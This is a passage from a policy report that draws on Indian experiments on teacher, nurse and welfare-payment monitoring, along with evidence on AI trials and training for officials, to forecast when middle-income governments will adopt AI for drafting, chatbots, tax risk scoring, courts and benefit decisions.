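Seva Mandir had earlier used a similar method in its own village schools, where it enforced the rules itself. *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, a summary from the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action, covers 113 of these schools. Linking teachers' pay to attendance recorded by cameras reduced absences, and pupils received about 30% more days of instruction. Teachers and nurses may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that who acted on the records mattered more than the machine that made them.

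Karnataka tried to close the Udaipur loopholes. *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna 2014) studies a programme that the state designed and ran itself. Staff in 140 of 322 primary health centres scanned their thumbs on arriving and leaving, and the data went to a central office by mobile phone every day. The state limited exemptions to five days a month for doctors, two for nurses and three for other staff, and told sub-district officers to approve more only rarely. It also added disease reporting to the device so that the programme would look less like surveillance. Staff still saw it as surveillance, and one nurse called it the "Punch-in and Punch-out machine."

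Attendance rose by 14.7% overall. The gain came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, whose attendance rose by 18%. Doctors had been present 36% of the time before the programme, and their attendance did not change.

Sub-district officers approved nearly every extra exemption, even though the state government could see this. The state urged them to be stricter in a series of video conferences, but this had no effect on absence. The officers told the researchers that they expected doctors to be present about half the time, and attendance made no difference to how they ranked the health centres in their area.

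Punishing employees was also difficult. To deduct a day's leave, the state had to send a memo, wait for the employee's explanation, and have the sub-district officer act on it. Deductions from the most valuable kind of leave also needed a presentation in the state capital and the agreement of a separate department. Officers never made a serious attempt. Dhaliwal and Hanna report that the state did not realize at the start how difficult this would be.

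There was a reasonable case for leniency. Doctors could earn more in private practice and rural posts were hard to fill, so tolerating absence was in effect part of their pay. Staff in the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, and the centres attracted fewer new nurses, technicians and pharmacists. But even a weakly enforced system greatly benefited the public, as babies in the areas the centres served were 26% less likely to be born under 2.5 kilograms.

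The effect was steady for ten months and then declined as the pilot wound down. The official who had introduced it had left, a quick succession of replacements had other priorities, and the researchers were less involved in daily monitoring. A new system may therefore need a committed official for longer than one usually stays in a post.

### Money that stopped passing through officials' hands

Unlike attendance systems, which threaten officials' free time, payment systems can threaten income they get from fraud. India's rural employment scheme guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Officials who managed it could claim wages for "ghost workers", people who did not exist or had not worked, and keep the money.

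In Bihar, village councils used to get money for wages in advance. When it ran out, a council had to request more, and approval from officials at two higher levels took three months on average. Details of who had worked often reached the public database many months later, when auditors could hardly check them. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment, run with the state, that randomised a different system across 195 blocks, the administrative units below the district. The council entered each worker's name and pay online, and the money moved automatically without approval.

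Spending on the scheme fell by 24%, but an independent household survey found no fall in work or wages, so most of the money saved had probably never been reaching workers. The share of one-worker households in the records that could not be matched to the census fell by 5%, and the median official working on the scheme declared 14% less wealth than the median official in the other blocks. The evidence on wealth is only suggestive, since it depends on what officials chose to declare. Santhosh Mathew, a co-author, had also headed the department that ran the reform, although the main result rests on two sets of administrative records and a separate survey.

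The reform gave almost every official involved a reason to object. Village officials could no longer claim for ghost workers as easily. They also had more work, because most lacked the equipment to enter the data and had to go to the block office to do it. Later they had to enter the same details again for the public database. Block and district officials lost the power to hold up a payment. The state had already tried to limit that power by instructing districts to refill any account that fell below 100,000 rupees, but the districts kept bargaining. They could not ignore the new software in the same way, because it left them out of the payment process.

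They could still lobby, though, and after seven months the state stopped the experiment. Officials argued that the new rules were destroying the scheme, and the only figures available at the time seemed to support them, because spending was down and workers were waiting longer for their pay. The delays were real, but the household survey that explained the fall in spending had not yet been analysed. The national ministry later used the survey results to argue successfully for a similar reform across India in 2015. Labour spending fell by 19% in the year a district adopted the reform and stayed lower for several years, so officials had not quickly found a way round it.

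Resistance delayed the reform in Bihar by about two years. A state without researchers in the field might never have learned that the early figures were misleading.

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh gave people in its employment scheme and on pensions a card linked to their fingerprints, and hired banks to pay them in their villages through local women. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports an experiment that randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts got the cards. After two years, half of the payments in the first group used the new system. Leakage in the employment scheme fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, and workers got their pay six to ten days sooner. The estimated fall in leakage was worth $38.5 million a year, against a cost of about $4 million.

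The two-year figure understates how long the change took. The project began in 2006 but made almost no progress in these eight districts until 2010, when the state restarted it with different banks, after others had solved the main problems elsewhere. Counting from 2006, it took six years to move half of the payments.

Local officials tried to influence who got the paying jobs, and cited problems for beneficiaries as a reason to delay. They were far more likely to pass on bad stories about the cards than good ones. By 2013, politicians had heard so many complaints that the state nearly scrapped the project. It kept the cards partly because of a survey in which about nine in ten people who had used them preferred the new system.

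When a reform takes a large sum from a few thousand officials and gives a little to each of several million villagers, the officials, who also write the reports that ministers read, will be better organised in opposing it than the villagers will be in supporting it.

### When the public pays for strict checks

Officials sometimes resist a new system for reasons other than self-interest, because limiting their discretion can also hurt the people they serve. Jharkhand required families to verify their identity by fingerprint before collecting subsidised grain. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies the change using a randomised experiment across 132 sub-districts and data on a later reform. The fingerprint check on its own did not reduce leakage, and it cut the benefits of families who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their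 ration card. In the later reform, known as reconciliation, the state used the fingerprint records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced its deliveries accordingly.

Leakage then fell, but many families also received less. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the period. Shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain on the black market could pass the shortage on to customers, and others had probably kept poor records without stealing anything.

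The researchers summarise this as less corruption at a substantial cost. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call that summary misleading and describe the result as "pain without gain". The two sides mostly agree about the numbers but disagree over how much weight to give reconciliation, the short-lived stage that was the only one to reduce leakage. For a forecaster, the more useful point is that the state dropped reconciliation even though it reduced corruption, and had good reason to, since people were going without food.

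Andhra Pradesh avoided most of this harm by letting people collect their money the old way if they had no card or their fingerprints failed. Muralidharan and his co-authors at first saw this exception as a flaw but later concluded that it was prudent. It may explain why some ghost workers remained. A review by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar of more than a decade of work on biometric checks lists safeguards first among its recommendations.

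### Designs that got past resistance

Udaipur and Andhra Pradesh both allowed exceptions to the rules, but with opposite results. In Udaipur, superiors used exceptions to excuse the officials being monitored. In Andhra Pradesh, exceptions protected people who were owed money. An agency that adds an override to an AI system should therefore ask who gains from its use. If a welfare officer can overrule a refusal, the applicant gains. If an auditor can dismiss a fraud alert about a colleague without giving a reason, alerts will probably be dismissed just as the nurses' absences were excused.

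Payment rules also helped in Andhra Pradesh. The state paid banks a 2% commission only in villages that had switched to the new system, and a village could not switch until 40% of its beneficiaries had enrolled, so the banks earned more by finishing the work. In Karnataka, the person who looked after each fingerprint device was supposed to lose money for every day it did not work, but in the first year the state paid everyone the full amount.

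Removing a step from officials' control also helped. The Bihar system cut two levels of approval, and Andhra Pradesh moved payments away from post offices and village officials. The researchers compared villages and recipients within the Andhra Pradesh experiment and found that the new payment route seemed to account for the faster payments, and the fingerprints for the fall in leakage. That comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

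Removing a step makes enemies immediately, however, and the reform has to survive until its benefits are visible. Andhra Pradesh gave its project senior attention and years to develop, and it reduced leakage gradually, so officials still had some reason to keep running the scheme. Bihar cut off income and power for several levels of officials in the same month. A government could also collect evidence from citizens from the start. A telephone survey of a few thousand beneficiaries would have cost Bihar little, and the minister could have learned from it within weeks that people were still getting work.

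These examples come from health care and welfare services in a few Indian states. Andhra Pradesh had a reputation for good administration, so its approach could fail elsewhere. Results from a village health centre, where the nearest supervisor may be an hour away, also may not apply to a court or a tax office.

### Trials of AI itself

There is much less experimental evidence on how officials in middle-income countries respond to AI, and the best-known trial tested training rather than an AI tool. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021), in *Training Policymakers in AI*, registered a plan to randomly assign 300 deputy ministers in Pakistan to three groups of 100. One group would attend a workshop on the benefits of AI for policymaking, another would attend a workshop on its dangers, and the third would get no training. The workshops were scheduled for two days in November 2021.

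*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports that training made officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to allocate more money to digitalisation. Citizens who rated civil servants on an online platform also gave the trained officials higher marks for effort, particularly on land disputes. World Bank economists point out that support for AI also rose among the officials' subordinates, who had received no training.

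The World Bank does not mention that another treatment in the trial had the opposite effect. Officials whom the researchers also exposed to activism about fairness in AI became less willing to adopt it, allocated less money and received lower ratings from citizens. Senior officials' support therefore seems easy to raise or lower. A scandal over a wrongly denied pension could presumably reduce it as quickly as a two-day workshop raised it.

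The trial is only indirect evidence about today's AI. The workshops took place a year before ChatGPT's launch, when officials had little chance to try a general-purpose assistant. The researchers also measured what senior people thought and funded, and their sample did not include the clerks who have to change how they handle cases. United Nations University's *From Pakistan to the World* (2026) describes a far larger plan to teach more than a million civil servants about AI by 2028 through short digital lessons. These lessons may do much less than workshops for a select group, particularly if the learners' jobs don't change afterwards.

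A trial in Kenyan clinics gave staff an AI adviser, which improved record-keeping but did not significantly improve patients' outcomes. Better records help a government that wants to build further systems on them, but a health ministry deciding whether to pay for such a tool in every clinic would probably also want better outcomes for patients.

Other evidence is weaker or still to come. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes two Brazilian government offices, including a health department's internal control unit in the Federal District. The unit's staff were offered a 20-hour course on AI, and managers compared its performance in 2023 and 2024. The study had no similar office without the course, so it cannot separate the effect of training from other changes over that period, such as the great improvement in AI models. A registered trial, *AI-assisted teaching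 in Pakistan*, should be more informative about behaviour because the researchers plan to measure use from the tool's logs instead of asking teachers.

The largest studies of AI assistants in government offices come from the United Kingdom, a high-income country. According to the World Bank, more than 20,000 civil servants with Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and technical staff with AI coding tools saved 56 minutes. The Bank calls both studies randomised trials, but the savings are users' own estimates, which could easily be too high. If the 26-minute estimate were right, an official would gain about two and a half working weeks a year.

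### Will officials resist AI?

The Indian systems left officials worse off, but a drafting assistant mostly benefits them. A clerk who uses one to write letters keeps the same income and authority, and finishes earlier or gets through more work. Judges and teachers in middle-income countries began using chatbots without waiting for permission, whereas nurses in Udaipur did not start using the time-stamping machine on their own initiative.

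AI could also remove some of the extra work that made earlier systems unpopular. In Bihar, village officials had to travel to a block office to enter lists of workers. A model that reads a photograph of the attendance register could do most of this work, although officials who list fake workers would still dislike the system.

Much of the AI that governments buy is the kind officials welcome less. Models that flag suspicious invoices and benefit claims or suggest which firms to audit threaten the same illegal income as the payment reforms did. Software that allocates cases takes away a power that some officials sell or use to help friends. Court officers in Kenya can reject any suggestion from the mediation software, which probably made the software easier to accept.

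Officials can welcome or resist the same product depending on its settings. An assistant in a tax office can record how many letters each official drafts, how long each takes and how often the official overrules its advice. If managers use those logs to monitor and compare staff, some officials will avoid the assistant, or use it only for show while doing their work with a personal chatbot. Managers could also respond to the time saved by raising everyone's quota, and staff who expect that have little reason to report that the tool works.

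Better detection alone will not fix weak enforcement. AI could compare a nurse's claimed immunisation visits with vaccine records and catch a false excuse within a day. But supervisors in Udaipur already had graphs showing the rise in exempt days, and the Karnataka government received attendance data every evening. They lacked the will to use the information, or thought that using it would drive staff away. An AI system that gives the same supervisors more accurate warnings could have equally little effect.

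Officials should therefore resist little when a government first gives them access to an assistant, and most when a system starts to check their work or make decisions they used to make. A forecast could add little or no delay for resistance to assistants. For AI that cuts off officials' illegal income, the Indian cases suggest adding a couple of years and allowing for a substantial chance that the system stays installed but stops having any effect.

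### Why surveys find so little resistance

Governments' answers and the field experiments disagree partly because they draw on different people. The digital agencies that answered the World Bank are more like the Karnataka officials who designed the fingerprint programme than the nurses who had to use it. Those officials had also underestimated how difficult it would be.

Resistance can also appear in official records under another label. In Udaipur, deliberate damage was recorded as "machine problems" and absence as field work. A digital agency that sees half-completed forms and offices that still keep parallel paper files would naturally report poor data quality, the top obstacle in the survey. Some of that is surely due to old equipment and staff shortages, but some may be due to clerks who prefer that nobody can check what they did. The survey does not separate these causes.

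The experiments probably overstate how much officials across government resist new systems, because researchers who study corruption and absenteeism choose reforms that threaten corrupt or absent officials. Large trials rarely test tools that threaten no one, such as a better spell-checker. If most early AI in middle-income ministries helps with drafting and search, the survey answers may be roughly right for now, but may become too optimistic once the same ministries connect AI to payments, audits and case allocation.

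A tax authority could run a trial to measure how much of officials' resistance to a new system is resistance to being watched. It would give the same AI assistant to two randomly chosen groups of offices, tell one group that managers would see individual usage logs, and promise the other that they would not. After a year, it would compare how often officials in each group used the assistant. The trial would be cheap because the logs would exist anyway, but the authority would have to keep its promise to the second group even if a manager asked to see the logs.

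## Building a forecast from the evidence

Writers on AI in developing countries disagree widely about how fast governments will adopt it. Some think middle-income states can catch up within a few years because they have few older systems to replace. Others think these states will adopt AI only as fast as they can put their records in order, train staff and find money. Both groups rely on much the same evidence, so a forecaster has to work out which argument holds for each use of AI.

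### The case for leapfrogging

The Tony Blair Institute argues that low- and middle-income governments have fewer old systems and procedures to replace, so they can design services around AI from the start. They can also use increasingly capable and accessible tools that others paid to develop. The institute compares them with Germany and Japan in the late nineteenth century, which caught up by reorganising their states around technologies invented elsewhere.

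People in these middle-income countries also like AI more. In Indonesia, 78% of people think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, as do 74% in Thailand and 73% in Mexico, compared with 37% in the United States and France.

The World Bank (2026) made the boldest version of the claim when it launched its 2026 report. It said AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments act quickly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Those gaps are a large part of why development has been slow, so the claim is less bold than it sounds. It also covers development as a whole, including farms and firms, and includes no date for AI adoption in any ministry.

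A government without legacy software should find it easier to adopt AI, but most middle-income governments have some. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* lists such software among the reasons governments trail some private firms. The World Bank finds that tax and finance ministries at every income level commonly run management information systems, and Brazil's courts use several incompatible systems. Agencies that still work on paper have the least software to replace, but they also have the fewest records that an AI system can read.

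Public enthusiasm for AI is a poor predictor of how many people use it. In the first quarter of 2026, 47.8% of working-age people in France used generative AI, according to Microsoft (2026). In Thailand, where twice as many people approve of AI, the figure was 12.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The Tony Blair Institute warns that optimism tends to be higher where people know less about AI. Enthusiasm may still help a government that has already decided to launch an AI system, because fewer people will object.

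### The case for foundations first

The World Bank's 2026 report includes a detailed argument for adopting AI slowly. It sorts government agencies by readiness and recommends that those still working partly on paper adopt ready-made tools for low-risk tasks and run at most a few targeted pilots of anything more ambitious. Agencies with established databases and some capacity for oversight can adapt a model to their own records. Only the most advanced agencies should consider building models, and only in rare cases. The Bank also warns that adding AI to a badly designed process will automate its inefficiencies.

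In the World Bank's survey, governments reported shortages of data, money and talent. The Bank's October 2026 blog post, *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, adds weak electricity, management and institutions to that list. It also argues that countries differ sharply in their ability to turn access into better services.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps, each slower than the last: improving AI methods, making useful products from them, and changing organisations to use those products. Better models speed up the first step directly and the others only somewhat. For example, a new model does not shorten the 14 days that a Kenyan agency must wait before signing a contract.

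The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that weak data systems, unreliable power and institutions not designed for digital work are binding constraints for many governments. The World Bank accepts that agencies at the lowest level of readiness can start using general-purpose tools now. They disagree mainly over how much of the foundation work AI can do itself. If models can digitise archives, connect databases and help train clerks, governments can build the foundations and use them at almost the same time. The evidence supports the optimists on digitising printed records, but AI cannot give one agency the legal right to see another's files or make a supervisor act on a warning.

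The leapfrogging argument therefore fits access to AI, and its use for tasks that need no government records, fairly well, while the foundations argument fits routine use of AI for tasks that require case files.

### Published forecasts

A few companies have published estimates of how fast gaps in AI use are closing, but for the general population, not governments. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that use per person would be equal across American states in two to five years. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) revised this to five to nine years. One more round of data roughly doubled the estimate, which is a good reason to be wary of any convergence date based on a few months of growth.

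Anthropic found that use of Claude was not converging between countries. The 20 countries with the most use per person accounted for 48% of the population-adjusted total in February 2026, up from 45%. Anthropic also found that a 1% higher income per person goes with about 0.7% more use, so a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its use. These figures cover only Claude, so a country whose people prefer a rival product will look further behind than it is.

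Microsoft covers more products. It uses data collected by its own software, adjusted for how many people use other companies' devices, to estimate the share of working-age people who used any generative AI in a given period. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
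|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

AI use grew by 1.8 percentage points in the Global North and 1.0 in the Global South in late 2025, which Microsoft described as nearly twice as fast in the North. Relative to where each group started, growth was almost identical, at 7.9% and 7.6%. Two groups on the same adoption path a few years apart would also show a widening gap in percentage points at this stage, so these figures alone are weak evidence that the South is falling more years behind.

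The Global South also includes many of the poorest countries, and middle-income countries vary a good deal. South Africa was at 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, while Thailand was at 13.4% in the second. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, found that the gap widens sharply where annual output is below $20,000 per person, as it is in most middle-income countries. It also found lower use in countries where most people speak a language with little online text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

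Expert panels and forecasting sites such as Metaculus have mostly asked what AI will be able to do and when. None of the estimates above gives a date for AI adoption in a tax office, a court or a welfare agency, so a forecaster has to estimate one from past cases and growth rates.

### Starting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting uses the results of similar past projects, instead of a project's own plan, to predict how it will turn out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea because people who think through their own project step by step tend to overlook the delays that affect most projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who also studied overruns in IT projects, turned it into a procedure for public works. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, sets out how long they took, and places the new case in the middle of that range unless there is a specific reason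 to move it.

Earlier government software is a sensible reference class for an AI system that reads case records. Brazil's login came into routine use about four years after the decision, and India's Aadhaar took eight or nine years, leaving out its enrolment drive. Treasury systems took at least six or seven. Someone who knew nothing else about the new system should therefore guess six or seven years, with a fair chance of more than ten. Clean records already in place at the agency would be a good reason to shorten the guess, but faith in the minister would not.

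For a chat assistant that needs no records, the reference class might be consumer apps, which spread in months. Most systems resemble both consumer apps and government software. Suppose a forecaster thinks a letter-drafting tool is 70% like a consumer app, which would take two years to reach routine use, and 30% like government software, which would take six and a half. The weighted average is a little over three years. The weights are a judgement, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

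Some writers think no past technology is a suitable reference class for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their inference that if AI's impacts arrive gradually, AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It accepts that the impacts may be gradual, but only at first. This objection matters little for a forecast of which ministries will have signed contracts by 2029, because such a forecast assumes only a gradual start. Forecasts for dates after about 2035 should have very wide ranges, partly because the objection matters a lot there.

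### The logistic curve and the lag

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off when few non-users are left. The logistic curve has this shape:

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, t0 is the date when the share reaches one half, and k sets the speed. Growth from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years, which is 11 years if k is 0.4 a year.

The curve becomes a straight line if one replaces each share with its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)). The equation is then logit s(t) = k(t − t0). If two groups have the same k but reach one half at different dates, their logits on any given day differ by k times the number of years between them. Dividing by k gives the lag:

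lag = (logit s1 − logit s2)/k

In 2023 about 60% of high-income tax authorities and 35% of upper-middle-income ones used AI. The logits of these shares are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and −0.62, a difference of 1.02. If both groups follow the same logistic curve with an invented growth rate k of 0.4 per year, the upper-middle-income group is about 2.6 years behind. The logit of 90% is 2.20, so that group would reach 90% by 2030, after (2.20 + 0.62)/0.4, or about seven years.

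The answer depends heavily on k. The table gives the value that each of several series implies, calculated from its first and last points.

| Series | Period | k per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authorities using or installing AI, mostly in rich countries | 2018–2023 | 0.56 |
| American public employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 2023–2025 | 0.52 |
| American public employees who use AI several times a week or daily | 2023–2025 | 0.35 |
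| Upper-middle-income tax authorities using AI | 2018–2023 | 0.32 |
| Working-age users of generative AI, Global North | 2025–2026 | 0.28 |
| High-income tax authorities using AI | 2018–2023 | 0.25 |
| Working-age users of generative AI, Global South | 2025–2026 | 0.22 |
| Personal income tax returns filed online | 2014–2023 | about 0.14 |

With k at 0.25, the value for high-income tax authorities, the lag is 4.1 years and the upper-middle-income group reaches 90% in 2034. This lag matches the four to five years read directly from the series. With k at 0.56, the lag is less than two years and the group reaches 90% in 2028.

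The 0.56 is too high for this purpose. Stenbøg's series rose from 45.6% in 2018 to 93.1% in 2023, but it includes administrations that had not finished installing AI. In 2023, 24% were only planning to use it, according to RegFollower. The administrations also started from a high base by public-sector standards, according to the newsletter of SUFE, a finance university in Shanghai.

The forecast is also sensitive to small samples. The 10% of upper-middle-income authorities that used AI in 2018 was about four out of 43. If one more had used it, k would have been 0.28 instead of 0.33, and the 90% date would have moved by about a year and a half.

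The formula also assumes that both groups have the same growth rate, k. This was not true of tax authorities. The difference in logits between middle-income and richer countries shrank from 1.35 in 2018 to 1.02 in 2023, even though the gap in percentage points was wider in 2023. Among ordinary users, the difference in logits between the Global North and South grew slightly, from 0.68 to 0.74, with the South about three years behind. So middle-income tax offices were catching up with those in richer countries, but the general population of the South was not catching up with the North's.

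Gallup polling reported by Smart Cities Dive found that 43% of American public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in spring 2023, and 21% used it several times a week or daily, up from 10%. On the fitted curve, occasional use had reached 21% around the end of 2023, so frequent use was about two years behind. That gap is a useful estimate of the time between trying a tool and relying on it in offices with good computers and few language problems.

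Online filing is the slowest series. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) reports that the share of returns filed online rose by 18 to 24 percentage points in ten years across the main taxes, reaching nearly 90% for personal income tax. Most of the countries covered were rich, and many governments pushed taxpayers hard to switch. The series is probably a pessimistic guide, since it starts when most people already filed online and mostly tracks the reluctant ones. But it shows how long it can take to reach full routine use after most people have switched.

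### Dates for five functions

The estimates in the next table are this reference's own. Each is the year by which half of the 106 countries that were middle-income in July 2026 will have reached the stage. Every country counts once, whatever its population. The estimates refer to the finance ministry for drafting, the tax authority for chatbots and risk scoring, the court system for case handling, and the largest welfare agency for benefits. The range in brackets should contain the true year four times out of five.

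| Function | Access | Contract | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and translation | already reached | 2028 (2026–2031) | 2031 (2028–2036) |
| Citizen chatbots | 2028 (2026–2031) | 2029 (2027–2033) | 2033 (2029–2041) |
| Tax risk scoring | 2027 (2025–2030) | 2028 (2026–2032) | 2032 (2029–2039) |
| Court case handling | already reached | 2030 (2028–2035) | 2035 (2031–2045) |
| Benefit decisions | 2030 (2027–2036) | 2033 (2029–2041) | 2038 (2032–after 2050) |

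Access includes tools on officials' own phones if those tools can do the task. Courts already have access because a public chatbot can summarise a petition. The same chatbot doesn't count as access for benefit decisions, because it cannot check a claim against a payment record. A citizen chatbot counts only if it runs on a language model, and its use is routine once it answers a tenth of the authority's enquiries. Any risk-scoring system that learns from past returns counts, so the risk-scoring row mostly measures predictive AI. The benefit decisions row covers predictive AI, generative AI and agents, and the other rows cover only generative AI and agents.

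The ranges extend further on the late side because a few government software projects are delayed far longer than the rest. Upper-middle-income countries will probably reach each stage a year or so before these dates, and lower-middle-income ones a year or two after. The tax series suggests a lag between the two groups of only about 1.3 years in 2023, but the UN's e-government index suggests one closer to a decade.

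The date for routine use of AI in drafting is based on its use by American public employees. If frequent use kept growing at the same rate, half of them would use AI several times a week by late 2029. Adding the three-year lag between the Global North and South gives late 2032. Finance ministry staff write far more than nurses and police officers do, so the estimate for them is a year or two earlier. The contract date is based on the World Bank's survey, in which a third of lower-middle-income respondents had enterprise licences, and on suppliers' habit of adding assistants to office software that ministries already buy. This bundling could bring the date forward to 2026 or 2027. Shadow AI could delay it, since a ministry whose staff already use free tools may see little reason to pay.

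Citizen chatbots are easy to launch, but it is harder to make them an important part of a public service. Between a quarter and a third of middle-income tax authorities had some kind of chatbot in 2023, and replacing a script with a language model takes a modest amount of work. Routine use is delayed mainly by poor performance in local languages. A chatbot may also attract few users, as with India's Kisan e-Mitra. Chatbots become much more useful when they can carry out requests, and one at Singapore's tax authority already lets taxpayers change their payment plans. But connecting a chatbot to taxpayers' accounts again raises the problems of records, security and legal responsibility.

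The access date for tax risk scoring is taken almost directly from the adoption curve. At each group's own growth rate, the share of authorities using AI passed one half in 2025 in upper-middle-income countries and will pass it in 2027 in the lower-income group. Some of that use will be for purposes other than risk scoring, so 2027 is a slightly cautious choice. Tax authorities have good records, a strong interest in revenue, and only small teams to train, so the forecast sets the later dates earlier. The Indian field experiments are the main reason for putting routine use as late as 2032. Inspectors who profit from choosing whom to audit can ignore a list of suspicious firms, much as health officials in Udaipur excused absent nurses.

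For courts whose files are already digital, Brazil's experience suggests three to five years from a first generative AI project to routine use. Most middle-income courts do not have digital files, and India's were still running pilots 19 years into digitisation, so the estimate for them is about four years longer. Routine use could come considerably sooner if judges are enthusiastic. A court that only had to approve the chatbot its judges already use could skip much of the software work, though it would still have to protect confidential cases.

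Benefit decisions come last because they need linked records, a contract, cooperative staff and a legal basis for refusing people, all in place at once. A records project that starts in 2027 might finish in about 2032. A tender then takes another year or two, partly overlapping with the records project, and Aadhaar's history suggests about four more years before use is routine.

The evidence on accuracy also supports forecasting a late date, because it gives ministries good reason to wait. In the trial in Bangladesh, the model that used phone records found 32% of poor households, compared with 52% for the usual survey of household assets. Choosing people at random would have found 21%.

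Other cases move the benefits estimate earlier. Brazil already has a single registry that connects poor households to many programmes, and the World Bank reports that machine learning has helped catch fraudulent claims in the Philippines. During the pandemic, Togo scored every mobile subscriber to find the poorest and sent them emergency payments over the phone network. It had no good alternative, since it had no comprehensive registry and needed to pay people quickly without meeting them. A government facing a flood or a famine might make the same choice, and the system could stay in place after the emergency.

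### Where a straight extrapolation fails

The tax series tracks systems that took specialists months to build and could each do one job. Adoption could follow a much steeper curve, with a different midpoint, for a model that a ministry can use on the first day and that improves every few months without any work on its part. There is weak evidence for this in the American figures, where occasional use by public employees grew about twice as fast as AI adoption did in rich countries' tax offices. But the American figures count individuals who try a chatbot, while the tax series counts authorities that install a system, so the comparison may exaggerate the change.

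AI agents could make staff surveys a misleading measure of adoption. If software opens each file, checks it and prepares a decision overnight, clerks would report no AI use in an ordinary week, although AI does most of the work. Surveys would then show use falling while the state relied on AI more. The share of cases that AI handles would be a better measure.

Agents could also make agencies technically ready for AI decisions years before they are legally ready. They may cut the time it takes to connect old databases, but the World Bank argues that they demand more of a government than other kinds of AI. The agency has to decide in advance what an agent may do, how it logs its actions and what happens when it fails. An agency could therefore be technically ready in 2029 but not legally ready until 2035.

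Citizens' use of AI could bring the dates forward. Their AI assistants will start looking up rules, checking eligibility and perhaps filing forms, whether or not governments have planned for it. An office that receives ten times as many well-written appeals because AI has made them easy to write may have to use AI to answer them. No past technology in the reference classes put this kind of pressure on the state.

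A logistic curve cannot show adoption falling, as it might after a scandal. Between 2015 and 2019 an automated system at the Dutch tax administration wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, a disproportionate number of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt, and the government resigned over this in 2021. The World Bank warns that such errors may take longer to find where institutions are weaker, so a scandal in a middle-income country could be larger by the time it became public. It would probably stop that country from using AI in benefit decisions for several years and make neighbouring governments more careful, but it would do little to stop officials from drafting letters with a chatbot.

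The effect of a budget crisis is harder to predict. A finance ministry short of money may cancel new licences, which delays contracts, or freeze hiring, which makes AI more attractive to officials covering the vacancies. Existing systems could suffer most because they need money every year for monitoring and updates.

The curve also assumes that every country eventually adopts. That is plausible for drafting, but some countries may decide, after a fair test, that AI should not assess benefit claims. If only 45% of middle-income countries ever allow it, adoption will never reach half of them. The open-ended range in the last row of the table allows for this.

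### Indicators that would score the forecast

Some of these predictions can be checked within two or three years. The expected values below follow from the growth rates and dates above.

| Indicator | Latest value | Expected value | Adoption is faster than forecast if | Adoption is slower than forecast if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age users of generative AI, Global South (Microsoft) | 16.2%, mid-2026 | 23%, mid-2028 | above 28% | below 20% |
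| Upper-middle-income tax authorities using AI (ISORA) | about 35%, 2023 | 58%, 2026 | above 70% | below 45% |
| Lower-middle-income governments with enterprise licences (World Bank survey) | 33%, 2026 | about half, 2028 | above 75% | still about a third |
| Brazilian judges who use their court's generative tool weekly | very few, 2024 | half, 2029 | half by 2027 | below a quarter in 2029 |

The first indicator is the quickest to check but the least informative about governments. The second is the most relevant. The OECD published tax administrations' figures for 2023 in 2025, so those for 2026 could appear around 2028, although the IMF's report on the same survey has come out more slowly. The third depends on the World Bank repeating its survey and more governments responding, because with 12 respondents one country's answer can change the result by eight points. For the fourth, Brazil's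 National Justice Council would have to ask judges how often they use the official tool, as well as whether they use AI.

Procurement records would help test the forecast contract dates. Generative systems made up 7.6% of the AI contracts that the World Bank identified, across all years and income groups. If they still make up less than a tenth of middle-income governments' new AI contracts in 2028, either the forecast dates for drafting and chatbot contracts are too early or nearly all generative AI is arriving inside other software. Supplier invoices could show which explanation is correct.

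The table of dates contains 13 predictions, not counting the two stages already reached. If the ranges are well calibrated, about ten or eleven of the true dates should fall inside them. But the predictions are not independent. If AI is much better at cleaning old records than this forecast assumes, the predicted dates for courts and benefits will both be too late because of a single misjudgement. A fair evaluation should therefore consider which assumption failed as well as how many dates were wrong.

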